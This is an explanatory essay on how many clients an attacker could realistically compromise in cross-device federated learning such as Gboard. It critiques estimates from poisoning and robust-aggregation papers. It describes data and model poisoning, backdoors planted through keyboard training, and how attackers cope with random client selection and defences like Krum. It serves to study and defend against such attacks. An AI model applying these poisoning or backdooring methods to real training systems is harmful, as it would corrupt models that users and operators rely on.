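# Plausible Fractions of Compromised Clients in Cross-Device Federated Learning

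## What is a compromised client, and why does its share matter?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a new version of the model. Google researchers introduced the term in 2016. Google has since used the method for Gboard, its keyboard app for phones, and Apple has used it for its QuickType keyboard and for speech recognition in Siri.

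The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. There are typically between two and a hundred, and most take part in every round of training. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones and other consumer devices in very large numbers, and only a small fraction takes part at any one time. An attacker who controls a single client could do great damage in the cross-silo setting but may have an insignificant effect in the cross-device setting.

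Cross-device training is vulnerable because the clients belong to strangers and the server cannot look at the data they train on. An attacker who controls enough clients can try to corrupt the model that everyone else receives. Researchers' estimates of how many clients an attacker could plausibly control differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

### One round of training

Gboard's next-word model, for example, suggests "and", "too" and "so much" after a user types "I love you". The model is small, with about 1.4 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes how Google trained it on text that users had typed, which each phone stored locally.

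A phone is available for training only while it is charging, idle and on an unmetered network such as home Wi-Fi. The phones that can be picked to train a particular model are its task population, of size N. N can be far smaller than the number of people who have the app. For the next-word model, Google accepted only phones in North America with at least 2 gigabytes of memory, a sufficiently recent version of Gboard and the US English model enabled.

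The server draws a random sample from the phones that have checked in. The number of clients it uses in one round is the round size, n. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, where n was typically a few hundred. Google's server used reservoir sampling, which gives every item in a passing stream the same chance of selection. It usually invited 130% of the clients it needed, because 6% to 10% of phones dropped out on average and it ignored the slowest.

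The server then sends each chosen phone the current model and a training program. The program trains the model on the text stored on the phone, about 400 sentences on average. The model predicts each next word, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word the user typed more probable. The phone's update is the parameters after training minus the parameters before it. The phone sends this update to the server and keeps the text.

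Finally the server combines the updates. Its method of doing so is the aggregation rule, and the simplest rule is an average in which phones with more text count for more. If phone k trained on d_k sentences and returned the update u_k, and D is the number of sentences on all n phones together, then

new model = old model + Σ (d_k / D) · u_k

and the next round starts from the new model. The next-word model needed about 3,000 rounds, spread over four to five days, in which 1.5 million clients processed 600 million sentences.

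A plain average does not distinguish honest updates from malicious ones. Google's system could also encrypt the updates so that the server could recover only their sum, which protects users' privacy but makes a bad update harder to find. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen federated learning platforms from industry and universities, only three of which include an aggregation rule designed to resist malicious clients.

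Google has moved away from this design. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that Gboard models now train in secure hardware on the server side, using encrypted data that phones upload. Phones in that system no longer compute updates, so an attacker who controls one can send false data but cannot forge an update. The research on poisoning, including the dispute over realistic fractions of compromised clients, concerns the older design.

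### Malicious clients and what they send

A compromised client is a real user's device, already in the population, where an attacker controls the device or its training data. The simplest example is a phone infected with malware. The device has a genuine history and genuine data, and the attacker has to compromise such devices one by one or exploit a weakness that many of them share.

A fake client is an emulated device or an invented account that the attacker adds to the population. Fake clients are much cheaper than compromised ones because one computer can run many emulated phones, each fully under the attacker's control. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) argue in *Fake or Compromised?* that much of the confusion in the field comes from papers that assume one kind of client or the other and reach incompatible conclusions. They believe that large numbers of fake clients threaten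 applications built on poorly protected third-party software, but that Gboard and Siri have defences that keep them out.

The main defence of this sort is attestation, in which a server asks for proof that a device and its software are genuine. Google's production system used Android's version. Bonawitz and colleagues claimed only that it gave "some protection" against compromised devices, and said they did not try to address content farms, where people use ordinary, unmodified phones to steer a model. Every phone in such a farm would pass the check because the phone and its software are genuine.

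The content farm is an example of data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data on a client while its training software runs unchanged. With a keyboard, the attacker could type the same odd phrase thousands of times or get an app to insert it. The attacker needs to influence what the keyboard records, but Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that the attacker doesn't need access to the training program or the phone's memory.

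In model poisoning, the client sends the server a fabricated update. The attacker can ignore the stored text and choose the update's numbers directly. To do this, he must control the training software. On a phone, that means breaking through the operating system's security or using a rooted phone, on which the owner or malware has removed the system's limits on apps.

The extra control makes a stronger attack possible. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient, the quantity from which training computes an update, is always 0 or 1 with respect to either input, so no poisoned data can produce a gradient of 50, but a fabricated update can contain 50 or any other number. The model poisoner also sees the current state of the shared model whenever the server picks one of his clients, and can adjust the attack as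 training proceeds. The data poisoner cannot learn the state of the model in training even by watching the keyboard's suggestions, because those come from a separate, finished model.

A model poisoner can send any update that poisoned data could produce, so model poisoning is at least as powerful per client. But Avent and colleagues suggest that many more clients may be vulnerable to data poisoning than to model poisoning, especially in the cross-device setting. A claim about how many clients an attacker can corrupt therefore needs to specify the kind of poisoning.

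Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on inputs in general, so the keyboard would suggest worse words to everyone. Shejwalkar and colleagues regard this as a serious commercial threat even when accuracy falls by a few percentage points, because the operator may never learn that the model could have been better.

A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A keyboard, for example, might work normally except that it recommends a certain product after one phrase. Overall accuracy barely changes, so a backdoor is hard to notice, and its narrower aim may require fewer malicious clients.

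### The malicious share and the luck of the draw

The malicious share, M, is the percentage of clients in the task population that are malicious. A malicious client can affect a round only if the server selects it, so the effect on the model depends on how many malicious clients are selected. Two formulas relate M to that selection, with M written as a fraction (20% as 0.2).

If the server picks clients at random, each of the n places in a round goes to a malicious client with probability M, so the expected number of malicious clients in the round is nM. The probability that all n places go to honest clients is (1 − M)^n, so the probability of at least one malicious client is 1 − (1 − M)^n.

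Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices as the usual range for one round. At the two ends of that range the formulas give:

| Round size n | Malicious share M | Expected malicious clients per round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 10 | practically all |
| 50 | 0.01% | 0.005 | about 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 | about 39% |

In a round of 50 clients, an attacker who controls 20% of all clients has ten taking part on average, while one who controls 0.01% has none in 199 rounds out of 200. An experiment at the higher share therefore tests a constant attack on the model, and dividing its results by some factor does not give the results for the lower share.

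The larger round in the third row raises the chance of including at least one malicious client, but it also reduces each client's influence. A lone malicious client supplies one fiftieth of the updates in a round of 50 and one five-thousandth in a round of 5,000. Averaged over many rounds, malicious clients supply a fraction M of all updates whatever the round size, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found in their experiments that the round size n made no difference to how well the model withstood untargeted attacks. The chance of including at least one malicious client matters more for backdoors, because in some attacks a single appearance may be enough to plant one.

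Gboard's training run used 1.5 million clients over 3,000 rounds, or about 500 a round. If 0.01% of its population had been malicious, we would expect about 150 malicious contributions in total, and about one round in 20 would include at least one.

Both formulas assume that draws are independent, as does *DROP* (2025), a paper on a defence against poisoning. In fact, a server does not pick the same client twice in a round, which changes the odds slightly when the population is small. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) uses the exact calculation for 100 clients, five of them malicious, with 20 drawn per round. The chance of drawing at least one malicious client is about 68%, compared with 64% if the draws are treated as independent. With millions of phones, the two results are almost identical.

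A more serious problem is that the formulas assume every phone is equally likely to be picked. Only phones that are charging, idle and on Wi-Fi can take part, and Bonawitz and colleagues saw the number of participating phones vary fourfold over a day. An attacker who kept his phones plugged in around the clock would therefore control a larger share of the available phones than of the whole population. Google's older system limited this advantage by letting each client contribute only once in a set period, for example 144 hours, but such a limit helps only if a hijacked phone cannot evade it. The formulas therefore give a baseline that a patient attacker might exceed by a modest factor.

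Random selection also makes it hard for an attacker to guarantee several malicious clients in a round. In a simulated system of 100 clients from which the server draws ten, Chen and colleagues find that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability. Many attack papers avoid this problem by placing a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, which an attacker cannot do when the server picks at random.

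According to Chen and colleagues, attacks in the literature also often need 20% to 50% of clients to be malicious. In a simulation with 100 clients, 25% is only 25 simulated participants, but Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that it would be 250 million Android phones for Gboard, which has roughly one billion installations. They estimate that an attacker could compromise on the order of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

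## Where do the 10 to 50 percent figures come from?

The high percentages come from research on fault tolerance, where engineers ask how many parts of a system can fail before the whole system gives wrong results. They can calculate this limit without estimating how many parts will actually fail. In 2017 and 2018, researchers applied the same reasoning to machine learning, and papers on attacks later commonly assumed that 20% or more of clients were compromised.

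### Why one half is the natural limit

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger, although some may be traitors. They proved that with oral messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two thirds of all the generals are loyal.

The difficulty appears with only three generals. If Anna tells Boris to attack, and Clara tells Boris that Anna ordered a retreat, Boris can't tell whether Anna gave two different orders or Clara is lying. Computer scientists now use the word "Byzantine" for any component that may behave arbitrarily, either because it is faulty or because an attacker controls it.

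The one-third limit applies when the participants have no trusted central party. In federated learning, every client sends its updates directly to a server, which poisoning research usually assumes is honest. With an honest server, the limit rises to one half, for a reason from robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand bad data.

Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, which Davies and Gather (2005) trace to work by Hampel in 1968. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, defines it as the largest fraction of the data that someone could replace with arbitrary values without being able to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

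Suppose five phones send the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for one parameter of a model. The mean and the median are both 3. If the last phone sends 5,000 instead of 5, the median stays at 3 but the mean jumps to 1,002, and a larger value would move it further. The mean therefore has a breakdown point of 0. Two malicious phones can't push the median outside the range of the three honest values, but three can set it to any value. In general, the median of n values withstands (n − 1)/2 replacements, rounded down, which is just under half.

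No reasonable method can do better. Suppose half the phones send values near 3 and the other half send values near 5,003. Either half could be the honest one, and the server can't tell which from the values alone. Any estimate it chooses will be wrong by about 2,500 or more in one of the two cases.

The breakdown point is a worst-case measure, and Loh calls it "a very rough notion" that does not depend on the distribution of the data. It also does not indicate how likely any particular amount of corruption is.

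### From computing clusters to phones

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied these ideas to training models on many machines. Its example was an image classifier that Google reportedly trained on 16,000 processors in 2012. The version published at the NIPS conference, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), listed software bugs, network delays and biased data as possible causes of failure, along with deliberate attacks.

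In their model, every machine takes part in every round, so the malicious share of each round equals the malicious share of the population. In cross-device federated learning, the two shares can differ greatly.

Blanchard and colleagues first proved that a single malicious participant can control any weighted average. Suppose there are ten clients, the nine honest ones send values that add up to 27, and the attacker wants the average to be 100. He can achieve this by sending 973, but he has to know what the others sent to choose that number. Blanchard and colleagues assume that attackers know everything about the system and can work together.

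Krum replaces averaging with an aggregation rule that picks one client's update and discards the rest. The server assumes that at most f of the n clients are malicious. For each update, it finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. The server then applies the update with the smallest total to the model.

Krum counts only the nearest updates because attackers could exploit a rule that counted all of them. Some attackers could send very distant updates, which would pull the centre of the group away from the honest clients. Another attacker could then send an update at that centre, where the total distance to all the updates is smallest, and the server would choose it.

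Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum can tolerate f compromised clients out of n if 2f + 2 < n. With 100 clients, f can be as high as 48. *Brief Announcement*, a short version of the work, describes the limit as "(asymptotically) up to half of the workers", meaning that the tolerated fraction approaches one half as the number of workers grows.

The proof also has other conditions. The honest updates must be independent draws from the same distribution, and they must not vary too widely around the direction the model should move. A company training on its own processors can meet the first condition by dividing its data among them at random, but a keyboard's operator can't, because each phone holds whatever its owner typed. Even for this defence, then, one half is an upper limit under favourable conditions.

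Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, explicitly named phones and personal computers as the machines in federated learning and warned that these machines might be open to malicious and coordinated attacks. They analysed two aggregation rules that treat each model parameter separately. The first takes the median of the clients' values. The second, the trimmed mean, discards a fraction β of the values at each end and averages the rest.

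Both guarantees require the malicious share M to be below one half by some margin. For the trimmed mean, β must also be at least as large as M. But Yin and colleagues also worked out how the best possible error depends on M. If n machines hold s data points each, then for a well-behaved class of learning problems no method can guarantee an error below roughly

(1/√s) · (M + 1/√n)

The M in the brackets is the effect of the malicious machines, and 1/√n is the ordinary noise from limited data. With 500 machines, 1/√n is about 4.5%. The attackers' term is more than four times the noise at a malicious share of 20%, but less than one four-hundredth of it at 0.01%. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the formula leaves out constants and the number of parameters, and it describes the best available defence rather than a plain average. Still, they show that a theory whose guarantees extend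 almost to one half can imply that a small malicious share is a very different problem from a large one.

Yin and colleagues' experiments used much smaller shares of malicious machines than their theorems allow. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits, and the malicious machines swapped the labels, turning each 0 into a 9, each 1 into an 8 and so on. One experiment had two malicious machines out of 40 (5%). The others had one out of ten (10%), the smallest nonzero share possible with ten machines.

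A NIPS reviewer had already questioned the high shares when Blanchard and colleagues submitted their paper on Krum, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). According to the published reviews, the reviewer noticed that Krum did much worse than averaging when nobody attacked and began to show an advantage only once a third of the machines were malicious, which the reviewer called "an extremely high failure rate". After reading the rebuttal, the reviewer accepted that 33% was a standard test case in distributed computing, but still could not think of a machine-learning application in which it would arise.

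### The shares in papers on attacks

Defences said to withstand almost 50% compromised clients are an obvious target for researchers who design attacks. To show that such a defence fails, they have to attack with a share inside that range, and 20% looks modest next to a limit of 50%.

A recent example is *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), which cites earlier research as showing that a successful attack on a real system typically requires about 20% of the clients. *XFED* calculates that an attacker would need about 200,000 devices in a system with a million participants. According to the paper, running a botnet of that size (a set of infected devices under one operator's command) would be expensive and easy to detect.

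In their proposed attack, the infected phones don't communicate with each other. Each phone computes an honest update, then shifts it in a harmful direction that the attacker chose beforehand. The size of the shift depends on the sequence of shared models the phone has received. Removing the need for coordination doesn't by itself reduce the number of phones the attacker must infect.

Mouri and colleagues believe that malware could reach a significant proportion of clients, and they cite two families of Android malware, Triada and Joker. These are evidence that malware can operate on phones without the owner's knowledge, but they don't establish that one attacker could infect a fifth of the phones that train a particular model. The 20% figure began as the share of clients that attacks need in experiments, which isn't evidence that an attacker could compromise that many.

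The table lists the shares from the theorems, experiments and examples discussed so far. For comparison, it also includes *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, whose selection example appeared earlier.

| Source and setting | Total clients or machines | Used per round | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues, guarantee for Krum | any sufficient number | all | below 50% |
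| Yin and colleagues, guarantees for median and trimmed mean | any sufficient number | all | below 50% |
| Yin and colleagues, simpler model | 40 | 40 | 5% (2 machines) |
| Yin and colleagues, neural network | 10 | 10 | 10% (1 machine) |
| *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, selection example | 100 | 20 | 5% (5 clients) |
| Chen and colleagues, on what earlier attacks need | varies | varies | often 20% to 50% |
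| Mouri and colleagues, on what attacks typically need | 1,000,000 (illustration) | not specified | about 20% (200,000 clients) |

### Small simulations can't contain small shares

The percentages are high partly because the experiments are small. In a simulation of 100 clients, the smallest possible attack is one malicious client, or 1%, so a researcher can't test a rate of 0.01%. The next table compares this minimum with the largest number of malicious clients that Krum's condition allows when every client takes part.

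| Simulated clients | Share held by one malicious client | Most that Krum's guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 3 (30%) |
| 50 | 2% | 23 (46%) |
| 100 | 1% | 48 (48%) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 498 (49.8%) |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 4,998 (49.98%) |

A simulation needs 10,000 clients for one attacker to make up 0.01% of them, which is difficult with the standard datasets. The digit dataset that Yin and colleagues used has 60,000 training images, so 10,000 clients would have six images each, and most of a million clients would have none. Krum also becomes slow because the server must compare every pair of updates, and the number of pairs grows from 4,950 with 100 clients to about 50 million with 10,000.

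A researcher could imitate a low malicious share by letting the attacker appear only occasionally. With ten clients per round and a malicious share of 0.01%, an attacker should appear in about one round in 1,000. In that round he would supply a tenth of the updates, compared with one five-hundredth in a production round of 500 clients. A small simulation can therefore match the frequency of the attack or its strength in a single round, but not both.

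### Attackers who are always selected

A simulation can exaggerate an attacker's power even when the stated share is low. As mentioned earlier, many authors place a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. If k of the n clients in each round are malicious, the attacker supplies a fraction k/n of all updates, whatever share of the population he supposedly controls. With random selection he would supply a fraction M on average. The experiment therefore multiplies his participation by

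k / (nM)

If an experiment sets the malicious share of the population at 0.01% but puts one malicious client in every round of 100 clients, the attacker supplies 1% of the updates. That is 100 times the share expected from random sampling, and a reader who looks only at the 0.01% figure would miss it.

The factor equals one if the fixed number of malicious clients per round matches their share of the population, for example when 20 of 100 clients are malicious and every round of ten contains exactly two of them. The attacker's average participation is then correct, but the number of malicious clients no longer varies between rounds. With random draws, about 10% of rounds would contain no malicious clients, and about 11% would contain four or more.

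Random draws are also the reason why Chen and colleagues arrive at 71 clients out of 100 for an attacker who wants at least four in a round of ten with 99% probability. The number is easy to check. If K of the 100 clients are malicious, the probability that exactly j of the ten chosen are malicious is

C(K, j) · C(100 − K, 10 − j) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up the results for j = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives the probability of fewer than four, and subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of at least four.

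| Malicious clients out of 100 | Average number in a round of ten | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | none |
| 5 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 2 | 90% | 11% |
| 40 | 4 | 99.6% | 63% |
| 68 | 6.8 | practically all | 98.88% |
| 69 | 6.9 | practically all | 99.09% |

The exact answer is 69. Treating the ten draws as independent gives Chen and colleagues' figure of 71. The difference is small and does not affect their point.

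It is less clear how well the example applies to real systems. It requires the attacker to control at least four of the ten clients, and so 40% of the updates, in 99% of rounds, which is a demanding standard. An attacker who accepts an average of four per round needs only 40 clients, and one who wants at least one client in 99% of rounds needs 36. The result also depends on the size of the round. If the server draws 500 phones from millions, an attacker needs only about 2% of the population to have at least four in 99% of rounds, but those four would supply less than 1% of the updates. To supply 40% of the updates in 99% of rounds, the attacker would need about 45% of the population.

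Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about attacks that last for several rounds. If the server picks a tenth of the clients each time, they put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001%, or 0.1 to the fifth power. That is the correct chance of one particular client being picked five times in a row. But an attacker with 20 of the 100 clients can use a different one each round, and the chance that at least one of them is picked in each of five successive rounds is about 61%. Random selection is therefore a severe obstacle for an attacker with very few clients, but it matters much less as that number grows.

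### The case for assuming the worst

Researchers who design defences have a good reason to consider high shares. An operator doesn't know how many clients an attacker controls, and the attacker can change methods after the operator has estimated the number. If a guarantee holds for every share below one half, the operator doesn't have to guess the exact share. Another of the NIPS reviewers praised Blanchard and colleagues for this, saying that earlier work on distributed learning had assumed well-behaved participants, while Blanchard and colleagues asked what was possible "in very pessimistic conditions".

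This argument works better for defences than for attacks. If a defence withstands 48 malicious clients out of 100, it also withstands one, because 47 of the 48 could behave honestly. But an attack that succeeds with 20 clients out of 100 may fail completely with one. A high share is therefore a conservative assumption for showing that a defence works, but it can make an attack look more dangerous than it is.

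Assuming a high malicious share has drawbacks even for a defence. An operator who uses the trimmed mean and prepares for a malicious share of 20% must discard 20% of the values at each end, or 40% in total, for every parameter in every round. Yin and colleagues note that too large a β, the fraction trimmed from each end, can make the result worse. Krum similarly requires the server to choose f, the assumed number of malicious clients, in advance. The NIPS reviewer who praised the pessimistic approach also asked how anyone would know that number.

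The guarantee also applies to the clients in a round, and random selection can give a round a larger share of malicious clients than the population has. Krum's condition allows at most three malicious clients in a round of ten. An attacker who controls 20% of a population of 100 would exceed that limit in about 11% of rounds, even though 20% is well below one half. Such large deviations are extremely unlikely with hundreds of clients per round.

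Attack papers also offer a separate defence of the high shares, that the malicious clients need not be real phones. According to Mouri and colleagues, two earlier papers, MPAF and PoisonedFL, propose fake clients as a cheap way to reach about 20% without breaking into anyone's device.

Fake clients enlarge the population they join, so an attacker needs somewhat more of them than he would need compromised phones. In a system with a million genuine clients, he could reach 20% by adding 250,000 fake clients or by compromising 200,000 genuine phones. The extra 50,000 matter little if each fake client costs almost nothing. But the server has to accept them, and Mouri and colleagues say that identity checks could expose fake clients and limit their use. Assuming 20% is therefore much easier to defend for a service that lets anyone register a client than for one that requires proof of a genuine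 phone.

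## Who puts the realistic share at 0.1 percent or below, and on what evidence?

The limits of about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning come from *Back to the Drawing Board*, a paper published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Its four authors were Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage of Google Research.

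Their complaint was that researchers had tested untargeted attacks, and defences against them, under conditions that large services don't face. The malicious share was only one of these conditions. For cross-device federated learning, their comparison looks like this:

| Setting | Practical range, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | Range in earlier research on untargeted attacks |
|---|---|---|
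| Clients in total (N) | about 1,000 to 10 billion | 50 to 100 |
| Clients per round (n) | a small fraction of N | all of them |
| Malicious share (M) | up to 0.1% for data poisoning, up to 0.01% for model poisoning | 20% to 50% |
| Training examples on an average honest client | 50 to 1,000 | 50 to 1,000, in cross-silo experiments only |
| Poisoned examples on one malicious client | up to 100 times the honest average, for data poisoning | about the honest average |

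The limits on M look exact in the table, but elsewhere the paper gives the limit for data poisoning more loosely, as "on order of up to 0.1%". An attacker with 5% of clients would refute that estimate, but one with 0.2% hardly would.

The 0.1% limits only the share of devices, so the last row also matters for how we read it. If 0.1% of clients each hold 100 times the average number of examples, together they hold about 9% of all examples in the population. Under the weighted average that Google used for next-word training, an attacker with a tiny share of the devices could have a much larger share of the influence, unless the server capped how much data it counted from each phone.

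The estimate also excludes fake clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a production service can keep them out, and argue that an operator who lets in millions of fake accounts should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning at all. This is a reasonable way to divide the problem, but it means the estimate applies only to services whose attestation works.

### Why is the limit for model poisoning lower?

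Shejwalkar and colleagues think a data poisoner can compromise "large percentages" of clients (0.1%) because data poisoning requires no access to the training software.

A model poisoner has to break into every phone he uses and keep control of it throughout training, because he doesn't know when the server will pick it. He also has to evade Android's checks for modified devices and malware scanners such as Google Play Protect. His forged updates have to fit a training program that the app's developers change frequently. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that all this would be expensive, and that someone with so many hijacked phones could use them for bank fraud or ransomware instead.

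These obstacles are good reasons to expect a lower share for model poisoning than for data poisoning, but they don't show that the difference should be a factor of ten rather than three or fifty. The paper contains no calculation of the ratio. The ratio would depend on how the attacker gained access. Malware with full control of a phone allows both kinds of poisoning, so an attacker who relied on it would have the same share for each. An attacker who could only insert text through an ordinary app might have a large share for data poisoning and none for model poisoning.

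Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that no realistic attacker falls between these two types. They classify attackers by whether they forge updates or only corrupt data, whether they can see the current shared model, and whether they adapt the attack during training. Of the eight possible combinations, they keep two: a data poisoner who can't see the model and prepares the data once, and a model poisoner who sees the model and adapts.

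Some of the other six are contradictory, such as a model poisoner who can't see the model. Others are possible but, in their view, pointless. To see the current model, an attacker must already have broken into phones that the server selects, and they think someone with that much access would forge updates because forging does more damage. This assumes that attackers always prefer the most damaging method, even if a milder one would be harder to detect.

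### The sources behind the two numbers

Shejwalkar and colleagues say they took their practical ranges from earlier publications about production systems and from "discussion among FL experts". For the two shares, they cite the survey by Avent and colleagues and an online document from a 2020 Google workshop on federated learning.

The survey offers little evidence for the numbers. In a passage on privacy, Avent and colleagues ask what fraction of clients it is reasonable to assume an adversary might compromise, but they leave this as an open problem. They also ask whether an attacker is likely to control both the server and many devices, or only one of them.

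Their chapter on attacks supports the ranking, but they say only that data poisoning may have wider reach. They call for research comparing the two kinds of attack, including how the results depend on the number of malicious clients.

The chapter does mention one specific percentage, from an experiment in which an attacker with 10% of the participating devices planted a backdoor. That is the share the attack used, and it isn't evidence of how many devices someone could compromise. Avent and colleagues also discuss defending against poisoning with differential privacy, which limits each client's influence and adds random noise. They note that this works only if the attacker controls a small number of devices, but again don't say how small.

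The remaining source is the workshop, which Shejwalkar and colleagues describe as discussion among experts. The 0.1% and 0.01% figures are therefore expert judgement. The paper does not derive them from a count of infected phones, a rate of failed attestation checks or a record of attempted attacks on Gboard. Both figures are also powers of ten, as one would expect from order-of-magnitude estimates.

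The experts were not a very independent group either. Kairouz was one of the survey's two editors and Ramage was one of its many authors, so some of the paper's citations are to work by the people who wrote the paper.

### How much is the judgement worth?

Expert judgement can be good evidence if the experts have seen data that outsiders haven't. Google runs Gboard, develops Android and operates Play Protect, so its staff are unusually well placed to know how many phones fail integrity checks and how often people try to abuse a popular app. But the paper does not show that Kairouz and Ramage used such data, and readers can't check a guess whose basis is private.

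Google also has an interest in the answer because it has built products on federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even simple, low-overhead defences are enough to protect such products against untargeted poisoning, which is easier to defend if few clients are compromised.

I would not give this much weight as evidence of bias. The paper's conclusion about defences doesn't depend entirely on the estimate, since its experiments also include shares of 1% and 10%. Some of its results are also unflattering to the industry. The paper reports that plain averaging is the only aggregation rule companies use in practice, and that model poisoning reduced accuracy under that rule even at a share of 0.01%.

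A more serious problem is that the difficulty and cost of breaking into phones limit the number an attacker can control, but the estimate is a percentage. The table applies it to populations from about 1,000 clients to 10 billion, so 0.1% ranges from one phone to ten million. No fixed level of difficulty or cost would stop an attacker at one phone in the smallest population but allow ten million in the largest. An attacker who can compromise ten phones already controls 1% of a population of 1,000.

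The estimate makes more sense for services of Gboard's size, the example Shejwalkar and colleagues use when they criticise the high shares. Their own reasoning would allow a much higher percentage for a small task population.

### Rival estimates

Later papers that also aim to be realistic give higher figures. Mozaffari and colleagues put the share of compromised clients below 1%. *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) allows up to 10% for data poisoning, and Chen and colleagues recommend testing attacks with 1% to 10% of clients compromised.

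| Source | Share presented as realistic | What it applies to | Reasons given | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | up to about 0.1% | data poisoning | the attacker needs no access to the training software | survey and expert discussion |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | up to about 0.01% | model poisoning | the attacker must break into each device and keep control of it | survey and expert discussion |
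| Mozaffari and colleagues | below 1% | compromised clients | malware and phishing take skill and money, and devices are scattered and differently protected | a description of one line of research |
| Liu and colleagues | up to 10% | data poisoning | the setting should match production systems | credited to Shejwalkar and colleagues, whose limit is 0.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1% to 10% | untargeted attacks and backdoors | large botnets are costly, and servers select clients at random | argument about cost, credited to Shejwalkar and colleagues |

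The upper limits range from 0.01% to 10%, a factor of 1,000. Part of this gap comes from comparing different attacks, but the limits for data poisoning alone, 0.1% and 10%, still differ by a factor of 100.

#### Below 1% compromised, but more than 10% malicious

The 1% figure from Mozaffari and colleagues is less of an estimate than it first appears. They divide existing research into papers that assume fewer than 1% of clients are compromised and papers that assume more than 10% are fake. They give sensible reasons why compromising many real devices would be hard, but those reasons don't lead to 1% in particular.

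They also propose a hybrid attack that combines the two. The attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and uses the synthetic images to make the updates from his fake clients more damaging. In one example, he compromises one of 1,000 real clients and adds 111 fake ones, which gives him control of 112 of 1,111 clients, or about 10%, although he has compromised only 0.1% of the real devices. Both 10% and 0.1% may be correct descriptions of this attack, so a percentage means little unless we know which clients it counts.

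Their experiments use malicious shares of 5% to 30%, and in some experiments all the malicious clients are compromised. The "below 1%" label therefore doesn't describe the conditions they tested.

#### How 0.1% became 10%

*BadSampler* reproduces the table of practical settings from Shejwalkar and colleagues and credits them, but its column headed "What we argue to be practical" gives a limit of 10% for data poisoning, where the original has 0.1%. The neighbouring column, for earlier research, still gives 20% to 50%, so the 10% didn't come from reading the wrong column. Nor is it an isolated misprint, since Liu and colleagues repeat the 10% limit when they describe their attacker, and in their introduction they call any share below 20% realistic. Neither the table nor the description of the attacker explains the change.

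The smallest practical population also changed. Avent and colleagues gave a typical range of one million to 10 billion devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues lowered the minimum to about 1,000, and Liu and colleagues lowered it again to about ten. Liu and colleagues' simulations would need a low minimum. In one, they divide 48,000 training images among clients at an average of 860 each, which implies about 56 clients. A single compromised client would be 1.8% of that population, so the simulation can't test a share of 0.1%.

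It is also doubtful that the data-poisoning limit is the right one for this attack. *BadSampler* leaves the data on the phone untouched but replaces the part of the training program that chooses examples, so that the model trains mainly on difficult ones. The model fits these examples and loses some of what it had learned before, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues call this data poisoning because the attacker doesn't forge updates directly, and they note that he needs only read access to the data. But he also needs to change the training software. By Shejwalkar and colleagues' reasoning, the limit for such an attacker is 0.01%, a thousandth of the share that Liu and colleagues allow him.

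Liu and colleagues dispute the claim that such an attacker would simply forge his updates. They argue that robust aggregation rules can catch forged updates, whereas updates from genuine data look much like those from honest training, so an attacker who cares about detection might choose the milder method. This is a fair objection to the idea that only two types of attacker are realistic, but it gives no reason to think that he could control 10% of clients.

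Another suggested route is for an attacker to insert malicious code while the system is being developed or maintained. But an attacker who can alter the app before release would reach everyone who installs it, not just 10% of clients.

#### The 1% to 10% range

Chen and colleagues reject shares of 20% to 50% because reaching them would require an implausibly large budget. That reasoning is sound, but they don't explain why 10% should be plausible, even though it would mean 100 million phones at Gboard's scale.

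Their other reason is that clients are selected at random. Random selection limits how often an attacker takes part in training but not how many devices he has compromised, so it can't be used to decide whether M should be 1%, 10% or 0.01%.

Chen and colleagues describe random selection with 1% to 10% malicious clients as a real-world scheme. They support this with two papers that they list elsewhere among works on backdoor attacks, not with an operator's records. Their simulations have 100 clients, so 1% is also the smallest malicious share they could have tested. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe 1% as impractically high.

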